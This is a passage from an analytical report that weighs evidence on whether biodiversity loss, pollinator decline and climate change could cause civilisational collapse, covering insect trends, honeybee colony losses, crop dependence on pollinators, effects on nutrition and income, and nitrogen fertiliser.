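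On 16 November 2026, about 75 MPs attended a debate on a petition for a televised national briefing on climate and nature. The broadcaster Chris Packham had started the petition, and more than 138,000 people had signed it. *Cross-party MPs call for televised climate briefing in packed debate* (Self, 2026) reports support from several parties. Many speakers cited the security assessment, according to *Why MPs want the public told the truth about climate and nature*, an account by Seddon, who supports the campaign. The government agreed to meet the campaigners but did not promise a briefing. The turnout is a sign of political concern, but it is not evidence about how likely collapse is.

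At the May hearing Sammy Wilson, a Northern Irish MP, asked how the assessment differed from the failed predictions in *The Population Bomb*. Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, replied that the destruction of nature had gone much further since the 1960s, and that governments could no longer rule out huge threats to security. Laybourn wanted them to judge tolerable risk by the standards they use for terrorism and war. This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely, because governments also prepare for terrorist attacks that they think will probably not happen.

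## The view that harm will be severe without collapse

Many writers who expect civilisation to survive still expect a great deal of harm. Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, thinks warming could leave a significant fraction of poor countries worse off than they are today. But he and others who share this view think most states will still be able to feed people and keep order.

### Losses that come with gains

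Lyon, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life on New Earth* that species losses vary greatly from place to place and that many places are also gaining species. They accept that species are disappearing unusually fast, and that 41% of amphibian species and 37% of shark species are threatened with extinction.

Ecologists have monitored plants and animals at some sites for 50 to 100 years. In the great majority of regions studied, plant diversity has held steady or increased on some measures. At individual sites, the average number of species has hardly changed, although new species have replaced many of the original ones.

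The number of species in each place can stay the same while the world loses species. Suppose ten islands each have ten species found nowhere else, 100 in all. If each island loses five of them, and the same five mainland weeds and insects settle on all ten islands, each island still has ten species, but half of the original 100 are extinct.

Local species numbers matter most for food production, but they do not show how many insects there are or whether new species play the same ecological role as those they replace. A meadow that loses five species of bee and gains five species of aphid has the same total. Andrew Gonzalez and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the records also represent the world's ecosystems poorly, partly because so many come from Europe and North America.

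Lyon and colleagues also draw on archaeology to show that people have lived well in very different environments:

- The peoples of the Pacific Northwest built large, complex societies without full-scale farming, by smoking and drying salmon for the winter.
- The Wari of Peru fed an empire from about 600 to 1000 CE in places with as little as 25 mm of rain a year, by building canals, reservoirs and terraces.
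- The Sámi of northern Europe have lived by fishing, hunting and herding reindeer on land that is under snow for up to eight months of the year.

They add that archaeologists have largely discredited the popular stories of collapse on Rapa Nui and among the Maya.

These examples show that people are adaptable, but they involve far fewer people than the eight billion alive now. Lyon and colleagues acknowledge that old-fashioned small-scale farming could not feed today's population. The Wari empire also ended, perhaps partly because of drought, so it is an example of local collapse as well as adaptation.

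Their more important claim is that today's food systems "may not always require high biodiversity", so the world might lose many species and still grow enough food. This cautious claim fits the fact that a few crops supply most of the world's calories. They also warn that many states now depend on uninterrupted trade to feed their people, so a food system that needs few species can still be fragile.

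### How few species would be enough?

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* (Wagner, 2026) tries to quantify this. Tandena Wagner works with the EcoResilience Initiative, which looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity.

Wagner first estimates how many species each ecosystem service needs in one region. Flood control needs about 15 kinds of tree and shrub, for instance, a fishery needs 20 to 50 kinds of fish, and pollination needs only the honeybee. The total is roughly 90 to 160 species per region. Wagner then multiplies this by the number of biomes (types of natural region, such as savanna or boreal forest), which ranges from 85 to 500 depending on how finely ecologists divide them. This gives about 7,500 to 81,500 species, which Wagner widens to 5,000 to 100,000, or at most about 1% of all species.

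Wagner admits that the method has several flaws. The list leaves out some services, including the ones that support all the others, such as soil formation. The calculation assumes that every biome needs every service, even salt lakes, and that no species provides two services or lives in two biomes. Some of these errors make the total too high and others too low. Several of the starting figures are little more than guesses.

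A more serious problem is that the count assumes normal conditions. Species that do the same job often respond differently to drought, disease or heat, so seemingly spare species act as insurance. Separate populations of one species can provide the same kind of insurance, which a count of species misses. Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the yearly catch of sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, would vary more than twice as much if the fish formed one uniform population instead of several hundred separate ones, and that the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

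Wagner accepted this objection and was more comfortable assuming that people need 20 to 30% of species. That would still leave a wide margin, because nobody expects 70% of species to die out within decades. But people can run short of a species long before it goes extinct, as happened with Newfoundland's cod.

The count also uses a lower standard than the survival of civilisation. Wagner describes the total as enough for "bare human survival". A few million farmers living without cities, trade or governments would meet that standard, although civilisation would have collapsed.

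Wagner's example of the Netherlands is better evidence because it is a real country with a working government. It scores only 28% on the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the wildlife in a place with what would live there without human disturbance. Yet it is one of the richest countries in Europe, and its wheat yields are more than twice the world average. Halstead makes a similar point about Europe as a whole, which lost 88% of its forest between 1000 BC and 1850 without a marked fall in crop yields.

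Neither example proves that the whole world could live this way. Dutch livestock eat soya from Brazil, and most Dutch river water comes from other countries, but the world has nowhere else to import from. Europeans also cleared their forests over nearly 3,000 years, which gave farmers plenty of time to adjust. Still, Dutch farms have kept going after the land around them lost most of its wildlife, so such a loss doesn't always make farming break down.

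### Better lives on a poorer planet

The Netherlands is an extreme case of a worldwide pattern. In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study, found that 15 of the 24 ecosystem services it examined were in decline, including pollination, pest control and wild fisheries. During the decades of this decline, people became healthier, richer and better educated. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues tested four possible explanations in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (2010).

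| Explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Life is getting worse, but the usual measures miss it | Poverty and child deaths fell, and poor and rural countries gained too; crime and displacement by war may have risen | Largely rejected |
| Food matters more than the other services | Food production outpaced population, but in some places the loss of other services cost more than the extra food was worth | Partly supported |
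| Technology has made people less dependent on nature | Farmers grow more on each hectare, but total demand for most services is still rising | Partly supported |
| The harm will come after a delay | Some fisheries failed suddenly after long overuse, but nobody knows how long a worldwide delay would be | Not ruled out |

Technology may only partly make up for lost ecosystems, because a water treatment plant or a fish farm usually replaces one service, while an ecosystem may provide a dozen. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues cite a review of mangroves, coral reefs and seagrass beds, which found that technology had replaced only 5 of the 19 services these ecosystems provided.

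The possible delay matters most for predicting collapse, and is another form of the Ehrlichs' argument about groundwater and soil. In the 16 years since the paper came out, the United Nations' index of life expectancy, education and income has fallen only in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and has since recovered. This makes a short delay less likely but hardly changes the chances of a 50-year delay.

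Average welfare also gives little warning of collapse. Syria's score on the same index was rising until shortly before the civil war. The paradox is strong evidence that losing ecosystem services does not automatically make people worse off, but much weaker evidence that no sudden breakdown will happen.

### Dangers that give no clear warning

Some scientists who doubt that species loss will destroy civilisation are much more worried about climate change. Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, considered each of the planetary boundaries and concluded that biodiversity loss, pollution, the conversion of land to farming, and excess nitrogen and phosphorus probably could not end civilisation. They thought that climate change, freshwater shortages and ocean acidification could.

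They argue that the experiments linking species diversity to plant growth are small, and that the local number of species often stays level because species new to the area replace those that disappear. They think the world might lose as many as half its species, which they consider a tragedy, but they cannot see how this would end civilisation if local numbers held up.

Like the Ehrlichs, they worry that people respond too late to slow threats such as climate change. Britain passed laws to clean up its air soon after the London fog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people, but the damage from carbon dioxide comes decades after the emissions. Warming also causes further warming, for example when melting ice exposes darker ground or water that absorbs more sunlight.

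Separate problems can also combine. In 2012 a heatwave in India increased the use of irrigation pumps and air conditioners until the power grid failed, leaving more than 600 million people without electricity. Kareiva and Carranza think scientists are most likely to miss combinations like this one.

Halstead reaches a similar conclusion about species, and he thinks there is minimal risk that ecosystem collapse would destroy world farming. His conclusions are not fully independent of Kareiva's, because Kareiva was one of his reviewers.

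Kareiva and Carranza's paper is too thin to settle the question. It discusses biodiversity in only a few paragraphs and does not examine pollinators, pests or any particular crop. Much of its argument rests on the difficulty of imagining how species loss could cause catastrophe. But its main warning, that ecosystems and societies interact in ways nobody foresees, should apply to species loss as well.

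The case about the oceans also has a factual problem. Kareiva and Carranza write that close to 20% of the world's protein comes from the sea. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization report they cite, fish provide about 17% of *animal* protein and under 7% of all protein, even counting freshwater fish.

They also use "existential" more broadly than most writers, to include the end of civilisation in a single region, so their worry about climate change covers local collapse. They describe the probability of an apocalypse as "vanishingly small".

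### Growth against warming

On climate, Halstead first argues that the worst emissions scenarios have become unlikely, as climate modellers now agree, and that earlier researchers overestimated how much fossil fuel could be extracted. In 2022 he put the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. His 2.7°C estimate is still close to the latest projections.

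Halstead then compares the damage with economic growth. In models that add up losses from floods, heat, poor harvests and other causes, 4°C of warming would reduce the world's income by about 5%. Other researchers estimate the effect of temperature on whole economies directly, and some find losses of around 25%. He trusts the first method more because results from the second depend heavily on its assumptions.

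The choice between them makes little difference to whether people would be richer than today. If average income grew by 1.5% a year before climate losses, it would triple by 2100. A 5% loss would leave people with 2.9 times what they have now, and a 25% loss would still leave them with more than double. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a loss of about 12% for each extra degree of warming. Their estimate implies a loss of around 30% at 4°C, which would leave the average person about twice as rich as today.

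These models assume that the economy will grow, then subtract the damage. If governments and trade broke down, that growth would not happen, so the models cannot show whether a breakdown is likely. Halstead acknowledges that they leave out tipping points and war, and do not explicitly model how warming might slow growth.

He also expects people to eat more on average than they do now, even with 4°C of warming, because farmers will keep improving their yields. The study he cites for this, by Michiel van Dijk and colleagues, only makes projections to 2050, when warming will almost certainly be far below 4°C. It is useful evidence about the next few decades but weak evidence about a much hotter world.

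Halstead thinks the most plausible route to indirect harm is damage to farming that causes civil wars, which then draw in other countries. He thinks climate change could contribute to conflict between India and Pakistan or India and China, but that other causes matter much more. His best guess is that the chance of an existential catastrophe by such indirect routes is about 1 in 100,000.

Halstead counts only disasters that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. A collapse from which people recovered after a century would not count, so it could be much more likely. He also says there is essentially no research on many of the factors in his estimate, which is a good reason to treat a figure as low as 1 in 100,000 with caution.

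Critics objected that Halstead paid too little attention to cascading risks, in which one failure sets off another. He replied that he had discussed tipping points at length and could not see how cascades would change his conclusions. His case is strong on how much warming to expect and on its direct economic costs, but weaker on whether failed harvests could bring down one government after another, because the economic models he relies on leave out conflict.

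## Pollinators and the food supply

Kareiva and Carranza thought civilisation could survive losing half the world's species. Pollination is a good test of their view because scientists have measured how much each crop's yield depends on animals. Most crops form seeds or fruit only when pollen moves from the male part of a flower to the female part. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, and wind pollinates maize. Apples, pumpkins and cocoa need insects, chiefly bees but also flies, including midges, and beetles.

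### Are insects declining?

Land insect numbers have fallen in most places where people have counted them for decades. Crocker (2026), in *Ecological dark matter*, puts the average decline at roughly 9% a decade, though other researchers dispute that figure. If that rate continued, there would be about 28% fewer land insects in 2060 than now.

Some local declines have been much steeper. In German nature reserves, the weight of flying insects caught in tent-shaped traps fell by 76% over 27 years. This result started talk of an "insect apocalypse", but in 2023 Jörg Müller and colleagues argued that unusual weather explained much of the decline.

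Weather radar detects flying insects as well as rain. *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* analysed ten years of radar records from across the United States and found no large-scale decline in day-flying insects, because increases in some places roughly offset decreases in others. But radar cannot distinguish bees from aphids, so pollinators may have declined while other insects increased.

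Ten years is also a short time, and a survey that starts late can miss the worst losses. *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century* (Neff, Bollmann and colleagues, 2026) used 1.2 million records to work out where 216 butterfly species and 595 species of wood-dwelling beetle lived in Switzerland between 1930 and 2021. The average number of butterfly species in a 5-kilometre square fell by 12%. Nearly all of the loss came before the 1980s, while farmers were buying tractors and ploughing up old meadows. In the lowlands, where most Swiss crops grow, the fall was 29%. A study of only the past four decades would have found a 6.5% increase.

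The largest gap in the data is in the tropics, where most insect species live but long-term surveys are rare, so the worldwide trend is unknown. Crocker reports that the few long tropical surveys mostly show declines. Tropical insects also live closer to the highest temperatures they can tolerate, so a given amount of warming should harm them more. There is no good reason to assume the worldwide trend is better than Europe's.

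### Butterflies, hoverflies and wild bees

Evidence on pollinators specifically is even patchier. Our World in Data's *How much of the world's food production is dependent on pollinators?* (2021) reports that grassland butterflies in 17 European countries had declined by about 25% since 1991. In the United States, Collin Edwards and colleagues found in 2025 that total butterfly numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020.

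There are many records of butterflies because volunteers like to count them, but butterflies pollinate few crops. Hoverflies, which matter more to farmers, declined by 26 to 37% in Britain between 2017 and 2024, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, a research institute. Other insect groups in the same surveys held steady or increased. Insect numbers vary a lot with the weather, so eight years is barely long enough to establish a trend.

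Wild bees are the most important wild pollinators of crops, but scientists know little about how many there are. Jones, in *Bee Reports over the Past Century Indicate a Loss of Diversity*, describes a worldwide analysis of museum specimens and naturalists' sightings. About 25% fewer bee species were recorded in 2006–2015 than in 1946–1995, though part of the fall could come from changes in where collectors went and what they kept. Even in Germany, which has an unusually strong tradition of studying insects, researchers who searched for repeated surveys of the same sites concluded that knowledge of long-term trends remains limited (*What evidence exists on wild bee trends in Germany?*).

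Wild pollinators have probably declined by roughly a tenth to a third in much of Europe and North America over recent decades, and some specialised species have declined far more. These losses are serious but far smaller than the complete disappearance that many studies of food production assume.

### Honeybee hives and honeybee deaths

American beekeepers regularly report losing around half their honeybee colonies in a year, yet the official number of colonies hardly changes. Both figures are right, because the first counts colonies that died during the year, while the second counts living colonies, including those that replaced the dead ones.

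The annual US beekeeping survey measures colony deaths. In *Preliminary Results from the 2025-2026 US Beekeeping Survey*, Giacobino, Steinhauer and colleagues (2026) estimate that beekeepers lost 39.9% of their colonies between April 2025 and April 2026, including 30.3% over the winter. The 2,327 beekeepers who responded kept about 13% of the country's honey-producing colonies. The previous year was the worst on record. Auburn University (2025), which leads the survey, put that year's loss at 55.6%, with about 40% of colonies dying over the winter.

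These rates leave out the new colonies that beekeepers create. After a bad winter, a beekeeper can split a strong surviving colony into two boxes and add a new queen to the box that lacks one. A beekeeper who loses 40 colonies out of 100 can split 40 of the 60 survivors and have 100 again by summer.

The US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) *Honey Bee Colonies* (2026) shows that US beekeepers lost about 1.31 million colonies during 2025, equal to about half the number they had on 1 January, but added about 1.45 million. On 1 January 2026 they had 2.81 million colonies, 6% more than a year earlier, although the April count was 1% lower than the previous April's. A separate USDA count, which covers only colonies that produce honey, gives 2.41 million for 2025, the lowest figure since 2008.

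High losses therefore mean extra cost and work for beekeepers, but not necessarily fewer bees for farmers. Steven Coy, the president of the American Honey Producers Association, nevertheless called the latest losses "a crisis in slow motion" in Auburn University's *The U.S. Beekeeping Survey released its annual colony loss estimates* (2026). Beekeepers consider a winter loss of about 21% acceptable, and nearly half of those surveyed lost more. But the average annual loss over the past 15 years is 42%, so beekeepers have long been replacing about two-fifths of their colonies every year. They can keep doing so as long as honey sales and pollination fees from fruit and nut growers cover the cost.

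Less reassuringly, many crops rely on a single species, the honeybee, which faces the same threats everywhere. The worst of these is the varroa mite, a parasite that feeds on bees and spreads viruses between them. USDA scientists who examined colonies that had died in early 2025 found mites resistant to amitraz, the chemical American beekeepers use most against them. About 1.25 million colonies, equal to more than two-fifths of the national total, were in California or arrived there in the first three months of 2026, mostly to pollinate almonds. Gathering so many colonies together makes it easier for parasites to spread.

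Elsewhere, hive numbers have mostly risen. Beekeepers worldwide kept nearly twice as many colonies in 2017 as in 1961. Eurostat's *Bee-utiful growth* (2026) counts 9.4 million hives on EU farms in 2023, 16% more than in 2020. Italy accounts for more than 800,000 of the 1.3 million extra hives, a jump so large that better counting may explain part of it.

The Estación Biológica de Doñana, a Spanish research institute, warns that managed bees compete fiercely with other pollinators for pollen. Farmers who bring in hives to make up for missing wild bees may therefore make wild bees even scarcer.

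### Why 75%, 35% and 3–8% are all true

People who write about pollinators and food usually quote one of three figures. About 75% of the world's leading food crops benefit from animal pollination, those crops make up about 35% of the tonnes that farmers harvest, and losing every pollinator would reduce total production by 3 to 8%. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

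In 2007 the ecologist Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues found that 87 of 115 leading crops, or about 75%, produce more when animals visit their flowers. This figure counts every crop equally, although farmers harvest about 80 times as much wheat as strawberries. When crops are weighted by tonnage, the share falls to 35%, because the largest crops are mostly cereals that don't need animals for pollination.

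Even a crop that benefits from pollinators usually produces something without them. Its dependence ratio is the share of its yield that is lost when animal pollination is removed. Researchers measure this by covering some flowers with fine mesh that keeps insects out, then comparing them with uncovered flowers. The ratio is close to 100% for a few crops, such as pumpkins, and zero for wheat. The total loss is then the sum, over all crops, of each crop's share of production multiplied by its dependence ratio:

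Loss = Σ (sᵢ × Dᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of total production that comes from crop i, and Dᵢ is that crop's dependence ratio. An imaginary country with three crops shows how the figures come apart:

| Crop | Share of production | Dependence ratio | Loss without pollinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Rapeseed | 20% | 27% | 5.4% |
| Apples | 10% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.7% |

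Two of the three crops (67%) benefit from pollinators. Those two make up 30% of production, and losing every pollinator would reduce the harvest by 12.7%.

Marcelo Aizen and colleagues calculated in 2009 that the world would lose between 3 and 8% of its crop production without pollinators. Our World in Data reports their results as 5% in high-income countries and 8% elsewhere, and suggests that the figure may now be nearer 10% because farmers are growing more fruit, nuts and oilseeds. Aizen and colleagues also found that replacing the lost tonnes would take a much larger percentage increase in farmland, which would destroy more habitat.

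The formula leaves out two things that would make the loss larger. Some crops, such as carrots, need insects to produce the seed for the next planting even though people eat the root. Poor pollination can also make fruit smaller or misshapen without reducing the number of fruits. But the formula also leaves out what farmers would do to reduce the loss, such as planting different crops, choosing varieties that pollinate themselves or pollinating by hand. Workers already pollinate most of the world's vanilla by hand, but few other crops sell for enough to cover the labour.

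### Losing Europe's wild pollinators

Unlike honeybees, which beekeepers can replace, a continent's wild insects could not be replaced quickly. Feuerbacher, Kempen and colleagues (*The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse*, 2025) estimated what would happen if Europe lost 90% of its wild pollinators by 2030 while its managed bees survived. They multiplied each crop's dependence ratio by the share of pollination that wild insects provide.

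For apples, pears and peaches combined, the ratio is 66.6%, and wild insects do 42.9% of the pollinating. Multiplying the two gives a 28.6% loss of harvest if wild insects disappeared and honeybees still provided the rest of the pollination. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of 7% to 37%. Rapeseed would lose 16%, soya about 10% and wheat nothing.

Feuerbacher and colleagues put these losses into an economic model of 273 European farming regions and their trade with the rest of the world. In the model, European yields fell by 7.8% on average. Output of the crops that depend on animal pollination fell by 15.5%, and the prices farmers received for them rose by 18.6%. World crop production fell by 0.3%, partly because Europe grows only about a tenth of the world's pollinated crops by value and partly because farmers elsewhere planted more.

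Losing only wild pollinators would reduce Europe's crop output by nearly 8%, while losing every pollinator would reduce the world's by 3 to 8%. These estimates are similar partly because Feuerbacher and colleagues weighted crops by value, whereas Aizen and colleagues weighted them by tonnes. A tonne of cherries is worth many times as much as a tonne of wheat, so fruit counts for much more in the European figure.

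In the model, farmers and traders see the collapse coming and adjust in time, so the results understate the harm a sudden loss would do. The model also leaves out the option of bringing in extra bees, which would reduce the harm. If honeybees could do everything that wild insects do, Europe could make up the loss by nearly doubling its 25 million colonies, at a cost of 2.1 to 3.6 billion euros a year. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, because honeybees pollinate some crops badly.

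A 90% loss by 2030 would require a decline of about 15% a year. European insect surveys have found declines of 0.8 to 14.1% a year, averaging 5.8%. At that average rate, a little over half of the insects would be lost in 13 years. Feuerbacher and colleagues call a 90% loss unlikely but do not entirely rule it out. Their 5.8% average combines surveys with very different methods, several of which cover insects that do not pollinate crops, and it is far higher than the worldwide estimate of 9% a decade.

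### Are crops already short of pollen?

If the decline of wild insects were already damaging harvests, more and more crop flowers should be getting too little pollen. Researchers can test for this by adding pollen to some flowers by hand. If those flowers produce more than their neighbours, the crop is pollen-limited, and the difference measures the missing yield.

Catarina Siopa and colleagues collected 165 studies of this kind, published between 1950 and 2019, with 790 comparisons on 86 crops. According to Courthouse News' *Managed honeybees might be masking a global pollination crisis*, the average shortfall shrank from roughly 73% before the 1980s to about 26% in the 2010s. It shrank in fields with managed pollinators but stayed at about 35% in fields without them.

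Crops as a whole have become less short of pollen over decades when wild pollinators were probably declining. The share of fields with managed bees hardly changed, so Siopa and colleagues think beekeepers and farmers have learned to place hives better and keep colonies healthier. Luis Navarro, a botanist at the University of Vigo, notes that fields with managed bees may also have had better crop varieties and better farming overall, which the study did not separate out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Agricultural production losses due to insufficient pollination have decreased thanks to honeybees* (2026), Anna Traveset, an ecologist, adds that more of the studies came from temperate regions than from the tropics.

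Estimates of the size of the shortfall are probably too high for whole fields. A plant given extra pollen on a few flowers may feed those fruits at the expense of others, so the treated branch does better than the whole plant would. Researchers are also more likely to test crops they already suspect are short of pollen. These problems affect the trend less, as long as they have stayed about the same over time.

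Another approach is to compare fields that insects visit often with fields they visit less. Katherine Turo and colleagues did this in *Insufficient pollinator visitation often limits yield in crop systems worldwide* (2024), and found that a lack of visits limited yields in 28 to 61% of their datasets, across 25 crops. Blueberries, coffee and apples were affected most often. In the remaining datasets, extra visits would not have raised yields, so those fields could probably lose some insects before the harvest suffered.

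About 42% of the fields that Siopa and colleagues studied had managed pollinators, and 68% of those relied on the western honeybee. If a new parasite or virus killed most honeybees, many growers would have nothing to replace them with. But the 3–8% estimate assumes that every honeybee, bumblebee and hoverfly has gone, so it is an upper limit on the damage from losing honeybees alone.

### Calories

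Tonnes are a poor guide to calories, because a tonne of wheat contains more than six times as many calories as a tonne of apples. Vegetable oils, which supply about a tenth of the calories people eat, allow a rough estimate of the calories at risk. Without pollinators, soya would lose about 19% of its yield, rapeseed 27% and sunflowers 54%, while oil palm is usually thought to depend much less on insects. Losing about a quarter of all vegetable oil is therefore a pessimistic estimate, and it would reduce the world's calories by about 2.5%.

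Fruit, vegetables, pulses and nuts supply roughly another tenth of the calories people eat. If a third of them disappeared, calories would fall by a further 3% or so. Losing every pollinator would therefore remove about 6% of calories, or perhaps 8% if farmers also ran short of seed for vegetables and fodder crops. With staple yields rising by about 1% a year, farmers would take six to eight years to make up the loss.

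A sudden 6% loss of calories would be a severe shock, and poor people would go hungry as prices rose. But the cereal harvest, which provides most of the food that people store and trade, would be unaffected. Losing a third of the world's pollinators by 2060 is a more realistic scenario. If yields fell in proportion, this would reduce calories by about 2% over 34 years. By the test in the first section, pollination is not an essential dependency for calories.

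### Nutrients

The foods that depend most on insect pollination are also the ones with the most vitamins. Timberlake, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *Pollinators support the nutrition and income of vulnerable communities*, traced this link from insects to people's diets in ten farming villages in Jumla, a remote mountain district of Nepal. Every two weeks for a year, they asked 776 people what they had eaten in the past 24 hours. They also recorded which insects visited which flowers, and swabbed the insects to measure how much pollen each species carried.

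Only 18% of the villagers' food by weight came from crops that benefit from pollinators, but those crops supplied 67% of their vitamin A and 68% of their folate, a vitamin that helps prevent birth defects. The villagers were already badly nourished, with just over half of the children under five too short for their age and only 3% of people likely to be getting enough vitamin A.

Timberlake and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the number of pollinators changed:

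| Scenario | Vitamin A | Folate | Farm income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local pollinators disappear | −21% | −19% | −44% |
| Decline continues to 2030 | −7% | −7% | −14% |
| Farmers provide all the pollination that crops can use | +5% | +9% | +15% |

The middle scenario assumes that every kind of pollinator declines by a third between 2021 and 2030. The figure comes from local beekeepers' reports about one species, the native honeybee, so it is a guess for the others. The model also replaces the lost food with rice with the same number of calories, so it cannot show whether people would go hungry. That assumption is reasonable, though, because the villagers already buy most of their rice and cooking oil from outside.

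Poor pollination is probably already killing people. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the world loses 3 to 5% of its fruit, vegetables and nuts because crops get too little pollination, and that this causes about 427,000 deaths a year. They drew on experiments on farms in Asia, Africa and Latin America, which suggested that a lack of pollinators caused about a quarter of the gap between poor and good yields. They then used an economic model to estimate how much less of these foods people ate in each country, and medical studies to estimate how many more people died of heart disease, strokes, diabetes and some cancers as a result.

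The 427,000 figure compares the present with a world in which crops get all the pollination they can use. It is not a forecast, though people sometimes quote it as one. The uncertainty range is wide, from 86,000 to 691,000 deaths. The medical studies mostly follow people who choose their own diets, and those who eat a lot of fruit tend to be healthier in other ways too, so fruit may not explain all of the difference in their health. The Nepalese research is not fully independent confirmation, because Smith is a co-author and its recovery scenario uses a similar method.

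Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that losing all pollinators would cause about 1.4 million additional deaths a year. Over 35 years that would come to about 50 million deaths, a catastrophe comparable to a major war. It would still be around 0.6% of the world's population, and most of the deaths would come from chronic diseases in middle and old age. Governments already cope with tobacco, which kills several times as many people every year.

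Vitamin pills, fortified flour and crops bred to contain more vitamins cost little per person and could prevent many of the deaths from deficiency. They would do less to prevent heart disease, because they do not replace a diet rich in fruit and vegetables. Malnutrition on this scale would be reason enough to protect pollinators even without a risk of collapse.

### Incomes

Farmers' incomes could fall much faster than the world's food supply. The 44% loss in the Nepalese villages came mainly from apples and beans, which families grow to sell. The loss varied greatly between households because some sell far more of these crops than others.

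Timberlake and colleagues assumed that the price of apples would stay the same, since a few villages are too small to affect the market. Their farmers therefore had less to sell at the same price. Feuerbacher and colleagues modelled a loss of pollinators across Europe and found that it raised crop prices by 8.4%, slightly more than it reduced yields. European farmers as a group gained, while shoppers paid more. Farmers therefore lose more when only their area loses pollinators.

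Countries that rely on exporting one pollinated crop are also exposed. Cocoa depends almost entirely on tiny midges for pollination, and Ivory Coast and Ghana grow more than half of the world's supply. Ghana's official cocoa harvest roughly halved between 2020–21 and 2023–24 because of disease, bad weather, smuggling and illegal gold mining. Many farming families suffered badly, and chocolate became much more expensive around the world. But Ghana held a peaceful election in December 2024, and the losing side accepted the result.

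Ghana is only one case, and its government was unusually stable to begin with. A similar loss might do more damage in a country already fighting a civil war. But losing income from pollinated crops could contribute to a local collapse far more easily than to a civilisational one, because the countries that depend most on these crops are few and scattered.

### Four years to live

According to a popular saying, humans would have only four years left to live if bees disappeared. People usually attribute it to Albert Einstein, but nobody has found it in his writings or speeches.

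The idea that humans would survive only four years without bees probably grew out of a line by Maurice Maeterlinck, a Belgian playwright who kept bees. In *The Life of the Bee* (1901), he wrote that more than 100,000 kinds of plant would disappear without bees, and possibly civilisation too. In 1941 a contributor to a Canadian beekeeping magazine, who said he was relying on memory, attributed a similar remark about 100,000 plants to Einstein. The four-year figure appeared in beekeeping magazines in the mid-1960s, about a decade after Einstein died. French beekeepers printed the saying on leaflets at a protest in Brussels in 1994, and newspapers repeated it after American bee colonies began to die in large numbers in 2006.

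The saying is wrong, whoever said it. Even without any pollinators, farmers could still grow wheat, rice, maize, potatoes and cassava, which together feed most of humanity. Farming has not always depended on the honeybee either. The peoples of the Americas fed large cities on maize, and native insects pollinated their beans and squash, long before European settlers brought the first honeybees there in the 17th century.

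### What would overturn this

Crops that benefit from pollinators are estimated to supply about a fifth of the calories people eat and to lose about 30% of their yield without pollinators. Losing every pollinator would therefore cut the world's calories by about 6%. The cut would reach 10% only if those crops lost half their yield. The shares of the diet are well known, so for that to happen, the estimates of how much yield depends on pollinators would have to be badly wrong, especially for oilseeds.

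These ratios could be somewhat wrong. Many come from small experiments with only a few varieties, and results differ between reviews. For example, Klein and colleagues put the ratio for peaches at 65%, but Siopa and colleagues' newer review put it at 37%. The most convincing evidence against the ratios would be whole fields of soya or rapeseed failing across a large region after pollinators had almost vanished, with no drought or disease to explain it. Nobody has reported such a case.

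A rise in pollen limitation in fields with managed honeybees would also be alarming, because it would mean beekeepers could no longer make up for the loss of wild insects. The studies that Siopa and colleagues collected end in 2019, before the two record years of American colony deaths, so repeating their analysis with data from the 2020s is the best way to look for an early sign. Better surveys in the tropics matter most for nutrients and incomes, because cocoa, coffee and mangoes grow where insects have been monitored least and where many people are least able to cope with a lost harvest.

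## Fertiliser, water, soil, pest control, crop genes and fisheries

Losing every pollinator would reduce the world's calorie supply by about 6%. Losing synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which comes from factories rather than ecosystems, would reduce it by several times as much. Food production also depends on phosphorus, water, soil, pest control, crop genes and wild fish. The same five questions apply to each, about calories, nutrients, speed, substitutes and likelihood.

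### Nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Air is 78% nitrogen, but in a form that most plants cannot use. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, which plants can use, and Carl Bosch made the process work on an industrial scale. Most factories first react natural gas with steam to get hydrogen. They then pass hydrogen and nitrogen over an iron catalyst, at 400 to 500°C and more than a hundred times normal air pressure:

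N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Making ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, uses about 4% of the world's natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency's briefing *How the energy crisis is exacerbating the food crisis*. China mostly uses coal instead.

Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) estimates that 48% of humanity, or nearly four billion people, rely on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser for their food supply. The estimate uses a chart that Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues published in 2008, and assumes that the share has not changed since. Other estimates are similar, with Vaclav Smil putting the share at about 40% around 2000, and Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli arriving at 3.8 billion people for 2019.

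These estimates assume current diets, which people could change in an emergency. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat about 55% of the world's crop calories directly, feed 36% to livestock and turn 9% into fuel and other products. Livestock return only 4 of those 36 percentage points as food, so people get 59% in all. If crop production fell by 48%, people could still get almost nine-tenths of today's calories by eating all the remaining crops themselves. But this would mean giving up nearly all grain-fed meat and biofuel within about a year, and sending the grain to whoever lacked it. No government has tried anything like this, and failure would mean an unprecedented famine.

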